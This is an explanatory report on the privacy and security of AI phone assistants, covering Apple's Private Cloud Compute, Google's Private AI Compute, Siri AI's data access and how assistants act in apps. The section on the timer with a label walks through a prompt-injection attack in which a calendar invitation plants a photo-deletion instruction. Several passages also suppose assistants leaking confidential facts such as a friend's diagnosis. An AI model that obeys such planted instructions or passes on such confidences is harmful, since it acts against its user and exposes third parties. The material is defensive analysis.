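1. Apple publishes the server software and adds its measurement to a public log. A measurement is a short number computed from all the bytes of a program, so that changing even one byte gives a different number. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove them without others noticing.
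2. When a server starts, its security hardware measures the software and signs a statement containing the measurement and the server's public key.
3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the log. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the request with the server's public key, so that only this server can read it.
5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and deletes the data.

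The public key has to be part of the signed statement. Otherwise a dishonest server could copy a genuine server's statement, add its own key and read whatever the phone sent. The log prevents a different attack, in which Apple prepares a special version of the software for one person under investigation. The phone would reject that version unless Apple had published its measurement in the log, where researchers could find it.

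PCC also makes it hard to pick out one person's requests. Converge Digest reports that requests use anonymous credentials and pass through privacy relays that hide where the requests come from. An attacker who took over one server would therefore have difficulty steering a particular user's requests to it.

Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software deletes the data. Someone has to read the code to establish that. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced public tools for this work, including a virtual research environment. Apple's promise not to retain data therefore depends on trustworthy hardware and on outsiders who examine each new version closely enough to notice a fault. Apple still collects some information about requests, such as their approximate size, the feature used and the time taken, but says it cannot link this to a user's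 account.

### Apple's move to Google and NVIDIA hardware

Until 2026, all PCC servers used Apple chips in Apple data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks. The new servers combine NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the software, and its phones accept only versions it has approved.

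On these servers, a user has to trust hardware from several companies, in a building owned by one of Apple's competitors. The main processors use confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the cloud company's software. Attackers with privileged access have sometimes learned secrets from such systems indirectly, for example by measuring how long operations take, so Apple does not rely on this isolation alone. It counts everything from the firmware to the application as part of the trusted computing base, and applies its publication rules to all of it.

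Apple has also added protection against tampered hardware. A public-key signature proves little if someone has replaced the chip that makes it, so Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. For components that could leak user data, at least two independent vendors must vouch for the software, so an attacker who obtained one vendor's signing keys would still need the other vendor's statement.

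The servers also handle data in separate compartments. A dedicated process reads each request first, since malformed input is a common way to attack a server. An isolated virtual machine holds the keys. The software that runs the model restarts often, which limits how long an intruder could remain in it.

Apple described the summer of 2026 as a preview period in which the servers would gradually reach the full set of protections. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it was using and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. Apple's older servers are still in use, so a request to PCC does not necessarily go to Google's data centres.

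### How Google's Private AI Compute differs

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 with much the same aim. Its brief promises that nobody except the user can get at the data, "including Google". The phone reaches the system through a longer chain:

1. A Google server checks that the phone is genuine and signs an anonymous token for it. The phone disguises the token before the signature and removes the disguise afterwards, so Google can't later connect the token with the phone that requested it.
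2. The phone shows the token to a relay run by another company, Cloudflare or Fastly. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Google and can't read the encrypted request.
3. The request reaches a frontend server, which passes it to other protected servers and then to Google's own AI chips, called TPUs.
4. The answer passes through a safety filter on its way back to the phone. The system discards the user's data when the session ends.

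The phone relies on Google's internal services to check the frontend server, whereas an iPhone checks a server directly by comparing its software with a public list. According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the phone has a public key built into its software, and a Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts messages for a server only if that server has a valid permit. Another internal service, Borg Prime, issues the permit after checking the server's attestation.

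Google also published less of the software. Its initial release put measurements of the programs in a public ledger, but not the programs themselves. An outsider could use a measurement to recognise a program they already had a copy of, but could not learn from it what an unknown program does.

### What NCC Group found

Anderson and colleagues work for NCC Group, a security company that Google hired for the review. Ten consultants spent 100 working days on it between April and September 2025. They examined code, the design and the access rules, but not the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that isolates most of the servers. They also depended on Google for some evidence. For instance, they lacked permission to inspect crash records directly, so Google showed them over a shared screen that a deliberate crash produced no copy of the program's memory.

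The review lists 11 findings, none rated above medium risk. Two of the three medium ones would let an attacker overload part of the system. The third is that if only one person is using the service at a given moment, Google could use timing to link a phone's contact with the token server to the request that follows. Google replied that the large number of simultaneous users makes this difficult. The reviewers agreed, but still considered timing the most prominent privacy risk, because a single insider might attempt it with little chance of detection.

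The reviewers also explain that the design cannot stop Google as a company from exposing user data, because Google controls Borg Prime and builds the TPUs. If it chose to, Google could have Borg Prime issue a false permit to an altered frontend server that copied every request. The relay would then be the only protection left, and only against an attempt to single out one user. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google acting as an organisation, which is a more modest claim than the one in Google's own brief.

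They consider this limit unavoidable for now, since a chip has to see the data it works on. Cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted data, but only for simple tasks, and running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks. Apple's system has the same limit, although two independent vendors and public software make secret cooperation harder.

A more practical weakness was that outsiders could verify the running system only if Google gave them internal access. Google said it planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and to extend its bug bounty to the service.

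### Green's business dinner

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued in June 2026 that the user's data would still be at risk even if both systems worked exactly as their makers intend. Green accepts that private inference, meaning running a model so that its operator can't see the data, probably works. But a useful agent also has to send queries and messages to other parties, who might learn something from them.

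Green's example is a business dinner for six. The agent has to find an evening when everyone is in town, choose a suitable restaurant, find a free table, book it and send invitations. It learns from the user's messages when the guests are free and that one of them, Mike, is badly allergic to Szechuan peppercorn. It may also come across a conversation revealing that Mike is having an affair. Private inference protects all of this information as long as the agent only reads and processes it.

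Next, the agent has to look for a restaurant. It might send a search engine a few narrow queries, each of which reveals a little. Or it might send thirty facts about the guests to an outside model and ask for a recommendation. Green considers this second design natural, because the outside model would probably be better at the job. But if the agent thought the affair was relevant to the seating, it could include it among the thirty facts, and Mike's secret would end up on another company's server even though the encryption had worked perfectly.

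The agent could reveal much less by asking the search service for every restaurant in the area with a table for six and checking the menus itself. The service would still learn the date, the area and the size of the party, and the restaurant would need a name for the booking. Attestation doesn't ensure that the agent chooses the less revealing query, because the same approved software could send either a detailed query or a broad one.

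Green is especially worried about companies that run both the agent and the search engine. They would have a commercial reason to let the agent send detailed queries, which could reveal wishes that users expressed only in private conversations. Green also worries about strangers, who can send the agent messages designed to extract data. Governments might also require agents to look for crimes and report them. Green points out that Britain can already order companies to change their systems, and that Apple proposed in 2021 to check users' photos for child abuse material.

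Green thinks a helpful assistant differs from an informer mainly in its prompting, and perhaps in some extra training. That seems right for a system whose instructions are secret. Publishing the software, as Apple does for PCC, would make it harder to hide a change from one to the other if the published software includes the model's instructions, but a government could still order the change openly.

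### Does Siri avoid the problem?

One reader replied that Green had misunderstood Siri AI. Based on press reports of Apple's briefings, the reader said that the software that coordinates requests runs on the phone, that Siri's knowledge of the world comes from an index Apple builds in advance rather than from a web search for each request, and that Apple's agents, whether on the phone or in the cloud, have no access to the public internet. The reader had not kept the sources, and wondered how Siri could book a restaurant without that access, suggesting that it might use apps on the phone.

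The first point is correct about the orchestrator, but it answers only part of Green's argument. The phone decides where each request runs and uses its own index and toolbox, but Apple's largest cloud model handles demanding agentic work. Keeping the orchestrator on the phone also doesn't determine what it sends out.

Apple's own terms conflict with a strong reading of the second point. According to Apple's *Search & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, when Siri needs information from the web, it may send Apple all or part of what the user asked, and Apple may keep it. Apple may use search queries to improve its search models, and may send a random sample of them to search tools for evaluation. It does not link the queries to the user's account. That helps if the query is about a solar eclipse, but a query about Mike's dinner could by itself identify Mike.

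Bloomberg Law's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, as telling journalists in June that requests are "never stored". This matches Apple's description of PCC but is hard to reconcile with its terms for web searches through Siri. Users can turn off Help Apple Improve Search in Settings, but Apple still stores Siri searches from users who have separately agreed to help improve Siri.

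Apple already has a technique, private information retrieval, that could hide some searches. It lets a phone fetch an entry from a server's database without revealing which one. Apple uses it to fetch ready-made images for common phrases and, in Visual Intelligence, to look up things the camera sees. The technique suits lookups in a prepared database better than open-ended web searches, which limits its use as a defence against Green's search engine. Apple does not mention using it for Siri's searches.

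Apple does not promise that its agents lack internet access in its announcement of Siri AI, its account of the PCC expansion or its current privacy pages. Scientific American describes a demonstration in which Siri got the World Cup schedule from the internet before planning a party. The Decoder reports on another Apple agent that changes compromised passwords automatically, which requires some contact with the websites. Siri might fetch the schedule through Apple's index, and the password agent might work through the phone's browser, so the models could still lack open access. But it makes little difference to Green's argument which program makes the connection.

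If Siri books the dinner through a restaurant app, the app's company receives the booking. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, written before Siri AI, warns that the app's privacy policy applies when Siri uses the app. The guests receive whatever the agent puts in their invitations. Apple's design may keep the restaurant search away from an advertising company, but Mike still has to rely on the agent not to mention the affair.

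## What personal data can the assistant read, and what does it keep?

Green's agent could reveal Mike's affair only because it had read the user's messages while looking for a free evening. Context assembly means gathering messages, events, files and screen content from several apps into one prompt. The app sandbox exists largely to prevent this, but an assistant that is part of the operating system is not confined the way an ordinary app is.

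Scientific American describes a demonstration in which Siri planned a World Cup party. Siri suggested dishes from the two countries that were playing and drafted an invitation with the menu for a group chat. It also found a mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's old messages, which an ordinary recipe app could not have done.

### How Siri finds the data

Siri's main source is the semantic index kept by Spotlight, the iPhone's search function. A semantic index lets software search by meaning as well as by exact words. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a talk for developers, explains how an app's content gets into it:

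1. The developer describes each item in the app as an "entity". In a chat app, the entities are contacts, conversations and messages.
2. Each entity follows one of Apple's templates, so that Siri can tell a message from a calendar event.
3. The app adds its entities to the index and marks which parts are searchable, such as the body of a message.
4. When the user asks for "the messages with Flare about movies", Siri finds messages that mention film titles, even if none contains the word "movies".

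The system orchestrator, which builds Siri's prompts, combines what it finds in the index with information from the screen. Apple says its software gives a model only the data it needs for the task.

Some apps have too much content to index, or keep it on a server. For these apps, Siri passes the relevant part of the user's request to the app, which does the searching and so learns something about what the user asked.

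Apple's staff have given different accounts of what Siri can do with indexed content. In the talk, Apple engineer Dan Niemeyer says that Siri can reason over it and use it to answer questions. But Apple's developer support, replying in the forum thread *IndexedEntities and Siri AI*, says that Siri uses the index to identify which item the user means, and can't answer a question about that item's details unless the developer has built an action for it. What Siri can do may depend on the kind of app. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*, reported that by July the only information testers had found Siri could get from other companies' apps was battery levels from electric car apps.

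Siri also has on-screen awareness, so it can use whatever is on the screen when the user makes a request. If the developer has labelled the items on the screen, Siri can look up details that aren't visible and act on them. Without labels, it can still read the text, according to Apple engineer Antonio Cancio. Leaving an app unconnected to Siri therefore doesn't stop Siri from reading the text the app displays.

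A third source is a record of what people do in their apps. After a user sends a message by hand, the app can report this to the system, which stores it in what Cancio calls a "temporary transcript". If the user often writes to a friend in one app, Siri can later choose that app without asking.

### Magic Cue and the Personal Data Engine

Google's Magic Cue, introduced with the Pixel 10 in 2025, gathers some of this context before the user asks for anything. It draws on sources such as Gmail, Calendar and the user's messages, and offers a suggestion when one seems useful. For example, it can show flight details when the user phones an airline.

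Android has a protected area for this kind of processing, the Private Compute Core, which Google added in Android 12. Features inside it can use sensitive data such as notifications and microphone audio, but, like AICore, they can reach the internet only through Private Compute Services. This limits where the data can go, but not which facts a feature combines or where on the screen it shows the result. Magic Cue also uses Google's private servers, so not everything stays on the phone.

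Samsung's equivalent is the Personal Data Engine, which works out a user's routines and preferences. Samsung (2025) lists two features that depend on it: Now Brief, which displays personalised updates, and a photo search. Users must consent before it reads photos, videos, audio files and calendar events. Samsung promises that the results stay on the device in encrypted storage.

Unlike a search index, Samsung's engine mainly produces new information. It uses other data to infer facts that nobody typed into the phone, such as "usually leaves for work at 7.40".

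### Raw data and derived state

Raw data is what people and apps put on the phone, such as a message or a photo. Derived state is what an assistant stores after processing that data, such as indexes, embeddings, summaries and inferred facts. Deleting a message removes the raw data, but anything derived from it may remain.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that represents the meaning of a text. Semantic search usually works by comparing embeddings. A common measure is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings a and b is:

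**similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)**

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths as vectors, so that only their direction counts. For example, if each embedding had only two numbers, the question "Who is ill?" might be (0.9, 0.1), "I start chemo on Thursday" (0.8, 0.3), and "The concert is on Thursday" (0.1, 0.9). The similarity to the question is 0.97 for the first message and 0.22 for the second, so the search finds the message about chemo even though it shares no words with the question.

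The numbers in an embedding look meaningless to a person, but they can be used to reconstruct the text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues showed this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their program guessed a text, then repeatedly compared the guess's embedding with the real one and corrected the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and most text messages are no longer than that. It also recovered patients' full names from clinical notes. The attack requires access to the model that made the embeddings, but a thief who can copy a phone's index can probably also get a model that ships with every phone of that type.

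Summaries are sensitive because they state the important fact in plain words and leave out the rest, which may include a request to keep it private. Inferred facts can be even more sensitive. An assistant could use a few hospital appointments and a change in routine to infer an illness that the user has told nobody about. The inference could also be wrong, and a user who doesn't know about it can't correct it.

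Derived data can outlive its source because each copy has its own deletion rules. Cancio tells developers to delete index entries when people remove the content, so removal depends partly on each app doing this properly. Siri has a separate conversation history, which Apple syncs through iCloud so that a conversation begun on a Mac can continue on an iPhone. Since iOS 27.2, Siri can also recall past conversations. A message that a chat app deletes after a week could survive in that history as part of one of Siri's answers.

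### One fact, from a message to a draft

Suppose Anna writes to the user: "It's lymphoma. I start chemo on Thursday. Please don't tell anyone at work." The next day the user asks Siri how Anna is doing. Later the user says, "Tell Ben that Anna and I can't make Thursday." Ben works with both of them. Siri searches for Anna and Thursday, finds the message and drafts: "Sorry, Anna and I can't make Thursday. She's starting chemo."

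The draft is made up, and Siri might well leave out the last sentence. But every step in producing the draft uses a function that Apple describes.

| Step | Where the fact is now | Permission that applied |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's message arrives | In the Messages app | Anna chose to tell the user |
| Messages adds it to the index | In the semantic index | No dialog; Siri AI is on and the user has not excluded Messages |
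| The user asks how Anna is, and Siri summarises her messages | In Siri's conversation history, on all the user's synced devices | The user's request, with no separate question about keeping the answer |
| The user asks for a message to Ben, and the orchestrator looks up Thursday | In a new prompt, on the phone or in Private Cloud Compute | The same general access to Messages |
| Siri writes the draft | In a message addressed to Ben | The user's request; sending it may need a confirmation |

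The permissions in the right-hand column cover apps and features, not Anna, her health or Ben. Once Siri has access to Messages, it can use the diagnosis to answer the user's question or to write to a colleague, and the phone treats both uses as the same kind of access.

Apple's principle of selecting only the necessary data doesn't help much here either. Anna's message explains why she can't come on Thursday, so it is the most relevant item on the phone, and a relevance filter would let it through.

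Apple says Siri's drafts in Mail and Messages can reflect how the user normally writes to each person, including tone and punctuation. The message to Ben might therefore sound just like the user. That makes the message easier to send without a careful look, but its writing style has no bearing on what Ben ought to know.

If the user now deletes Anna's message, its index entry should disappear too. The summary stays in Siri's history until it expires or the user deletes it, and Ben keeps the message he received.

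### When is a flow of information wrong?

Two possible tests of whether an assistant has respected someone's privacy are whether the data stayed on the phone and whether the user agreed. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test, contextual integrity, in 2004. On her account, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. She describes a flow by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is passed on, which she calls the transmission principle.

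Anna tells the user, a friend, about her diagnosis in confidence. The draft to Ben would give the same kind of information about her to a colleague, without that confidence. The draft passes a test of consent because the user agreed to Siri's access, but Anna never agreed, and she is the one who may have to explain her illness at work.

The same can happen without any data leaving the phone. Suppose the user is showing Ben some holiday photos when the suggestion "Anna's chemo, Thursday 10.00" appears at the top of the screen. Ben learns of a diagnosis that Anna trusted the user to keep private, even though the model ran locally and the index is encrypted.

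The user is partly responsible, since Siri only drafts the message and the user can delete the last sentence before sending it. But the user asked only for a message saying that two people couldn't come. Siri added the reason, and the request to keep it secret may not appear near the draft. When a suggestion pops up unprompted, the user can't review it before it appears.

A harder problem is that software can rarely determine which norms apply. Ben might be Anna's brother as well as her colleague, or she might have told him yesterday. A ban on reusing health information would be too strict, since Mike would want the restaurant to know about his allergy. The booking should mention the allergy but not his affair, even if both came up in the same conversation.

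Contextual integrity therefore works better as a standard for judging an assistant than as a rule to program directly. It does suggest useful features, such as showing the source of each fact next to a draft, so that the user would see that the sentence about chemo came from a private message. Apple already has part of this. According to its developer page, the index supports tracing a fact back to the app it came from. But the app's name alone would not remind the user what Anna had asked.

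### What can the user switch off?

iOS 27 came out on 14 September 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*. Four days later the EFF published a guide to restricting the new assistant. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, points out that turning on Siri AI merges it with Spotlight. The gesture that people used for finding an app or a contact now also opens Siri.

At first, users who wanted to keep Siri out of an app had to find several settings. They had to turn off the main one, Show Content in Search, separately for each app. Even then, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), neither users nor developers could block on-screen awareness. Users could only avoid it by turning off Siri AI and returning to the older Siri.

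On 26 October, Apple released iOS 27.2, which lets users exclude apps from Siri through a list called Excluded Apps in Siri's settings. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, notes that the EFF had campaigned for such a setting, even if it meant losing some features. If the user excludes Messages, Siri can no longer read messages aloud or reply to them. If the user excludes Signal, Siri can't answer questions about a Signal chat on the screen.

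The list is opt-out, so Siri has access to an app unless the user adds that app to the list. The same update also let Siri read more data, including photos attached to messages, the names of people invited to calendar events, voicemails, and Safari's history and reading list. Because of these changes, users who checked their settings in September had reason to check them again in November.

Google's main setting has the opposite default, since users choose which apps Gemini may connect to. But two other settings still expose unconnected apps such as Signal. Device Assistance lets Gemini read notifications, and "Use screen and app data" lets it read the screen. Users can turn off each setting only for all apps at once. Turning off Device Assistance also disables basic functions such as timers, so the EFF expects most people to have it on.

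| | Siri AI (iOS 27.2) | Gemini on Android | Samsung's Personal Data Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to app content | On until the user excludes the app | Off until the user connects the app | Needs consent for photos, videos, audio and calendar |
| Reading the screen | Blocked for excluded apps | One switch for all apps | Not described |
| Main way to limit it | Excluded Apps | Connected Apps, Device Assistance and the screen setting | Personal Data Intelligence |
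| Deletion of derived data | Separate setting for Siri's conversations | Depends on the activity settings for chats | Samsung deletes the analysed data when the user turns the feature off |

Samsung's rule on deletion is the clearest of the three because it explicitly mentions derived data. Apple's release notes say only that Excluded Apps controls which apps Siri, Search and suggestions can access. A user who excludes Messages after the conversation about Anna has no promise that the summary in Siri's history will be deleted.

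Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything* reports that the July test version lets users keep that history forever, for a year or for 30 days. Even with the 30-day setting, the summary of Anna's messages would still be stored after her first round of treatment ended.

The older Siri also kept other data. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, says that suggestions draw on browsing history, emails, messages, images, notifications and contacts. The Learn from This App switch lets the user stop an app from contributing. Apple may keep transcripts of requests for up to two years, under a random identifier that isn't tied to the user's account, and may keep a reviewed sample for longer. If the user dictates "Tell Mum that Anna has lymphoma", the transcript contains the diagnosis regardless of what else Siri has read.

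The Apple Intelligence Report covers only the last 15 minutes by default, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, and the longest setting is seven days. It lists only what left the phone, so it would not help the user find out why a suggestion generated on the phone mentioned chemo.

The EFF would also like a single switch that limits Apple's AI features to the device, like the one Samsung already has for Galaxy AI. Such a switch would not affect the draft to Ben if a local model wrote it. A later section covers an attempt to audit the kind of documentation that the EFF found poor.

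The phone's owner sets all these controls. Anna can exclude Messages on her own phone, but this doesn't affect the user's phone. If one member of a group chat leaves Siri's access on, the assistant can read what everyone has written. The controls also apply to whole apps, so the user can't block Siri from the conversation with Anna and still have it summarise messages from the plumber.

### Shared phones and employers' phones

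An assistant treats whoever is holding the unlocked phone as its user. This matters in families and couples, where people often know each other's passcodes. An iPhone has no separate accounts for different people. Android can give each person a profile with its own apps and data, but some manufacturers leave this out of their phones.

Someone with the passcode could always scroll through a phone's messages, but an assistant makes the search much faster. A jealous partner can ask "Who has she been meeting on Thursdays?" and get an answer assembled from the calendar, old messages and voicemails, without knowing which app to look in or what words to search for. A partner could also see Siri's synced history, because a conversation held on a private phone appears on the family's Mac if both devices use the same account.

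Excluding sensitive apps and keeping conversations for only a short time both reduce what a partner with access to the phone can find. But the partner can also open the Settings app, which contains both controls. There they can remove an app from the exclusion list, or read the list and learn which apps the owner wanted to hide.

On a phone that an employer manages, both the company and the employee have reasons to keep work and personal data apart. The company doesn't want a client's documents to end up in a private message, and the employee doesn't want a diagnosis to turn up in a work email. Android's work profile separates work apps from personal ones, and on an employee's own phone the company manages only the work side. The separation is less useful if an assistant can read the screen while a work document is open, so the company may want to block that access.

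Some organisations would accept Apple's AI features as long as no data went to a server. One administrator asked Apple for a way to enforce this in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on its developer forum. An Apple product manager replied that no setting allows only on-device features, although organisations can manage or turn off individual features. An employer therefore has to identify which features use the cloud and check again when Apple changes them. Even if the employer blocked all cloud processing, the local assistant could still read both the employee's personal messages and work emails, unless the employer or the employee also restricted which apps it could read.

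## How does the assistant get permission to act in other apps?

Siri's draft can hurt Anna only if Ben receives it, and Siri needs the messaging app to send it. The app sandbox keeps one app out of another's files and stops an ordinary program from pressing another app's buttons. Phone makers have given assistants two ways around this. An app's developer can declare functions, such as "send message" or "create note", for the assistant to call. The assistant can also use UI automation, which means reading the app's screen and simulating taps and typing.

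Android's system for declared functions is called AppFunctions, and Apple's is called App Intents. On Android, Gemini also uses a separate framework for UI automation.

### Declared functions and UI automation

Suppose the user wants to repeat last week's grocery order. If the shop's app declares a reorder function, the assistant calls it with the order number and gets back the total and the delivery time. If it doesn't, the assistant has to open the app, take a screenshot, find the button for past orders, tap it, wait, and take another screenshot. The developer utzcoz analysed Android's source code in a 2026 blog post and found that Android waits two to three seconds after each input before it reports that the screen has settled. An assistant that waits for this report needs at least 30 seconds for 15 taps.

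Declared functions are also easier to check than taps. A call to a payment function includes the recipient and the amount, so other software can check them against a limit before any money moves. A tap consists only of a pair of coordinates, and the same tap could add milk to the basket or close the account, depending on what is on the screen. A program therefore has to interpret the screen before it can block dangerous taps.

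With declared functions, the app's developer decides what an assistant can do. A bank could offer a function that returns the balance and none that transfers money. UI automation requires nothing from the developer. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) presents this to app makers as "agentic reach with zero code". But UI automation weakens Android's traditional rule that several parties must consent, because a developer who has written no code for assistants has not clearly agreed to anything.

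### A function call on Android

Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a user who has received a noodle recipe from Lisa by email and wants its ingredients on a shopping list. The assistant needs a search function in the email app and another function in the shopping list app. The call to the list app goes through these stages, the later ones according to utzcoz's reading of the code:

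1. **Declaration.** The list app's developer marks a function in the code as available to assistants and describes in plain English what it does and which arguments it takes.
2. **Indexing.** Google's library generates a file that lists the app's functions. Android adds them to a searchable index on the phone.
3. **Selection.** The assistant searches the index. Its model picks the function and fills in the ingredients from Lisa's email.
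4. **Caller.** The assistant sends the call to the system server, the privileged process that runs many of Android's core services. The server checks that the caller really is the app it claims to be, and that it may act in this user's profile.
5. **Enterprise policy.** If an employer manages the phone, the server checks whether the employer allows such calls.
6. **Permission and grants.** The server checks that the assistant has the general permission to execute AppFunctions and a grant for this particular app.
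7. **Enabled state.** The server checks that the function is switched on. An app can turn its own functions on and off while the phone is in use.
8. **Execution.** The server connects to the list app and passes on the call. The list app runs its own code, adds the noodles and returns the new list.
9. **Record.** The server adds an entry to a history of calls.

The general permission in stage 6 is a weak barrier by itself, because it belongs to a class that Android normally grants at installation. An allowlist of approved assistants is a stronger barrier. It identifies each assistant by name and signing certificate, so a fake app that calls itself Gemini would fail the check. A later section covers who gets onto such lists.

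Each grant lets one app use one other app, so Gemini would need one grant for the shopping list and another for the email app. The user can allow or deny each pair, and that choice overrides an administrator's. But a phone's system software can come with grants already in place, and these count as permission unless someone has denied access. A preinstalled assistant could therefore use some apps without the user seeing a permission dialog.

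The history, which Android keeps for seven days, records which assistant used which app, when, and for how long. Each entry also has a label for whether the call came from a user's request, a scheduled task or something else. The assistant supplies this label in its call, so it can't prove that the user asked for anything. The fields that utzcoz lists don't include the function's name or arguments. An entry could show that Gemini used the messaging app at 18.04, but to find out what Gemini did there, the user would have to follow the entry's link to the conversation, if it has one.

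AppFunctions requires Android 16 or later, and few people can use all of it yet. In May 2026, Google described the Gemini integration as a private preview with trusted testers, and limited the complete system to a small number of apps and assistants. Other developers can declare functions and test them on their own phones. Some integrations by Google's partners already work. On the Galaxy S26, a user can ask Gemini for pictures of a cat from Samsung Gallery and see them in the Gemini app. In February, McCullough also listed calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers.

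### Gemini's control of the screen

UI automation started as a beta feature in the Gemini app on the Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones. At launch it covered selected food delivery, grocery and ride apps in the United States and South Korea. Google planned to bring it to more phones with Android 17.

The user starts a task by holding down the power button and describing what the assistant should do. Android runs the app on a virtual display with its own simulated touchscreen and keyboard. Access to this framework, called ComputerControl in the source code, is more restricted than access to AppFunctions, because only apps signed with certificates that the system already recognises can get the necessary permission.

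The user may also see a dialog with three choices: Allow, Don't Allow and Always Allow. Always Allow removes the dialog from later sessions. Android won't start a session while the phone is locked, and it allows at most five at once.

In what utzcoz calls strict mode, the assistant can open only the apps it named when it requested the session. An older mode lets it open nearly any app. Both modes block the part of Android that displays permission dialogs, so the assistant can't tap "Allow" on a request for more access. Strict mode and the three-button dialog both depend on software settings, so the source code shows what Android can enforce but not which settings are active on a particular phone.

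Google has described the controls that users of Gemini get:

- **Access to apps.** Gemini starts a task only when the user asks, and can work only in apps the user allows. Google promised a setting for turning on automation app by app for later in 2026.
- **Progress notice.** The user can watch Gemini work by choosing "View progress". If the user does something else, a small notice stays at the top of the screen, and Google doesn't let the user dismiss it. The user can also take over at any point.
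- **Purchases.** Google designed Gemini to require confirmation before it buys anything. According to heise online's *Gemini for Android becomes agentic*, Gemini notifies the user when an order is ready, and the user reviews it and pays.

The last of these matters most for a pizza order, because a mistaken order costs nothing until the user pays. It helps less with harm that happens before payment. If Gemini types a gate code into a note for the driver and the app saves it immediately, the shop has the code even if the user never buys the pizza. McCullough writes that Gemini alerts users before "sensitive tasks" and gives purchases as the example, but does not list the others.

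The two Android systems also give employers different amounts of control. A company can block AppFunctions through the policy check in stage 5, but utzcoz found no such check for UI automation. If that is still true, a company that blocks an app's declared functions can't use the same policy to stop an assistant from operating the app through its screen.

### Schemas and risk on the iPhone

In Apple's App Intents system, an intent is an action that an app offers to the rest of the phone. If developers want Siri to be able to choose the action, they make the intent follow a schema, Apple's template for a common kind of action such as deleting photos or creating a timer. The schema defines the action's arguments, and the action is then added to the toolbox that Siri's model picks from.

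Apple's *Secure your app*, a talk for developers from June 2026, explains how the phone decides when to ask the user first. The talk uses an invented social network for tea drinkers called Loose Leaf, which has an intent for deleting photos. If Siri's model chooses that intent, the phone does the following:

1. It looks up the risk metadata for the schema, which describes the side effects of the action. Deleting photos counts as destructive.
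2. A risk evaluation component combines the metadata with what Apple calls the dynamic state of the system, meaning the circumstances at that moment.
3. If the combined risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm. If it is low, the action runs immediately.
4. If the user declines, the phone never calls the app's code.

Apple assigns the metadata to the schema, and every intent that adopts the schema inherits it. Apple treats deletion and actions that can send data out or change shared content as riskier than others. Many dangerous actions therefore require confirmation even if the app's developer never considered hostile input. The check happens outside the model, so a hidden instruction that fools the model doesn't automatically get past it.

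The metadata describes a type of action, though, and the damage often depends on the details. Deleting one of six blurred copies of a photo is much less serious than deleting the only picture of a grandparent, but both use the same schema. The dynamic state could help with some of these differences, but Apple doesn't explain what it contains or how the phone uses it, so developers can't predict when their users will see a confirmation request. Developers who build their own agents with the Foundation Models framework can add confirmations using tools that the next section covers.

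Apps have been slow to reach this system. Apple opened Siri AI to all developers in early November, but ordinary users still had to wait before they could do by voice what used to require opening an app (Antipov, 2026, *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать*, SecurityLab).

### The timer with a label

Apple uses a brewing timer to show why the type of action is a poor guide to its risk. The schema for timers includes an optional free-text label, and the model decides what to write there. That can make a timer risky, even though it seems reasonable to let Siri create one without asking because it deletes nothing, costs nothing and sends no data anywhere.

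With some invented details, an attack could go like this:

1. A stranger sends the user a calendar invitation. Its description contains an instruction to create a timer labelled "Delete the tea party photos".
2. The user asks Siri about the invitation. The model follows the hidden instruction and creates the timer. Nothing bad has happened yet.
3. Later, in a new conversation, the user asks which timers are running. Siri fetches the list, and the label becomes part of the new prompt.
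4. The model may take the label for an instruction and try to delete the photos.

By step 3 the prompt no longer contains the invitation, and the user has asked only about their own timers. A defence that trusted everything from the clock app would miss the stranger's words, because the model copied them into that app. The same could happen with any function that stores text written by the model, including those that create notes, calendar events or contacts.

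For this reason, Apple considers it unsafe to always skip confirmation for timers. Asking every time would be irritating, especially for someone with wet hands. The dynamic part of the risk evaluation is meant to separate requests that need confirmation from those that don't. One sensible rule would be to ask only if the prompt contains text from a stranger, though Apple hasn't published the rule it uses.

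A confirmation in step 2 would also have to show the label, because most people would say yes if Siri only asked "Start a four-minute timer?" The attack could still fail in step 4, since deleting photos is high-risk and likely to trigger its own confirmation. An attacker would therefore do better to choose an action that the phone rates as harmless.

### Actions from a locked phone

People can use Siri while cooking or driving without unlocking the phone, but a thief, or a colleague who finds the phone on a desk, can also try to give Siri orders. Each intent therefore has an authentication policy that determines whether the user must unlock the phone before the action runs.

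Developers set this policy themselves for intents they design. For intents that adopt a schema, Apple sets a default based on how sensitive the action and its data are, and developers can make it stricter but not weaker. If the schema for deleting photos requires an unlocked phone and Loose Leaf's developer tries to remove that requirement, the build fails with an error.

This protects users from developers who put convenience first, and it doesn't restrict careful developers. A banking app, for example, can require an unlocked phone for an action that Apple considers harmless.

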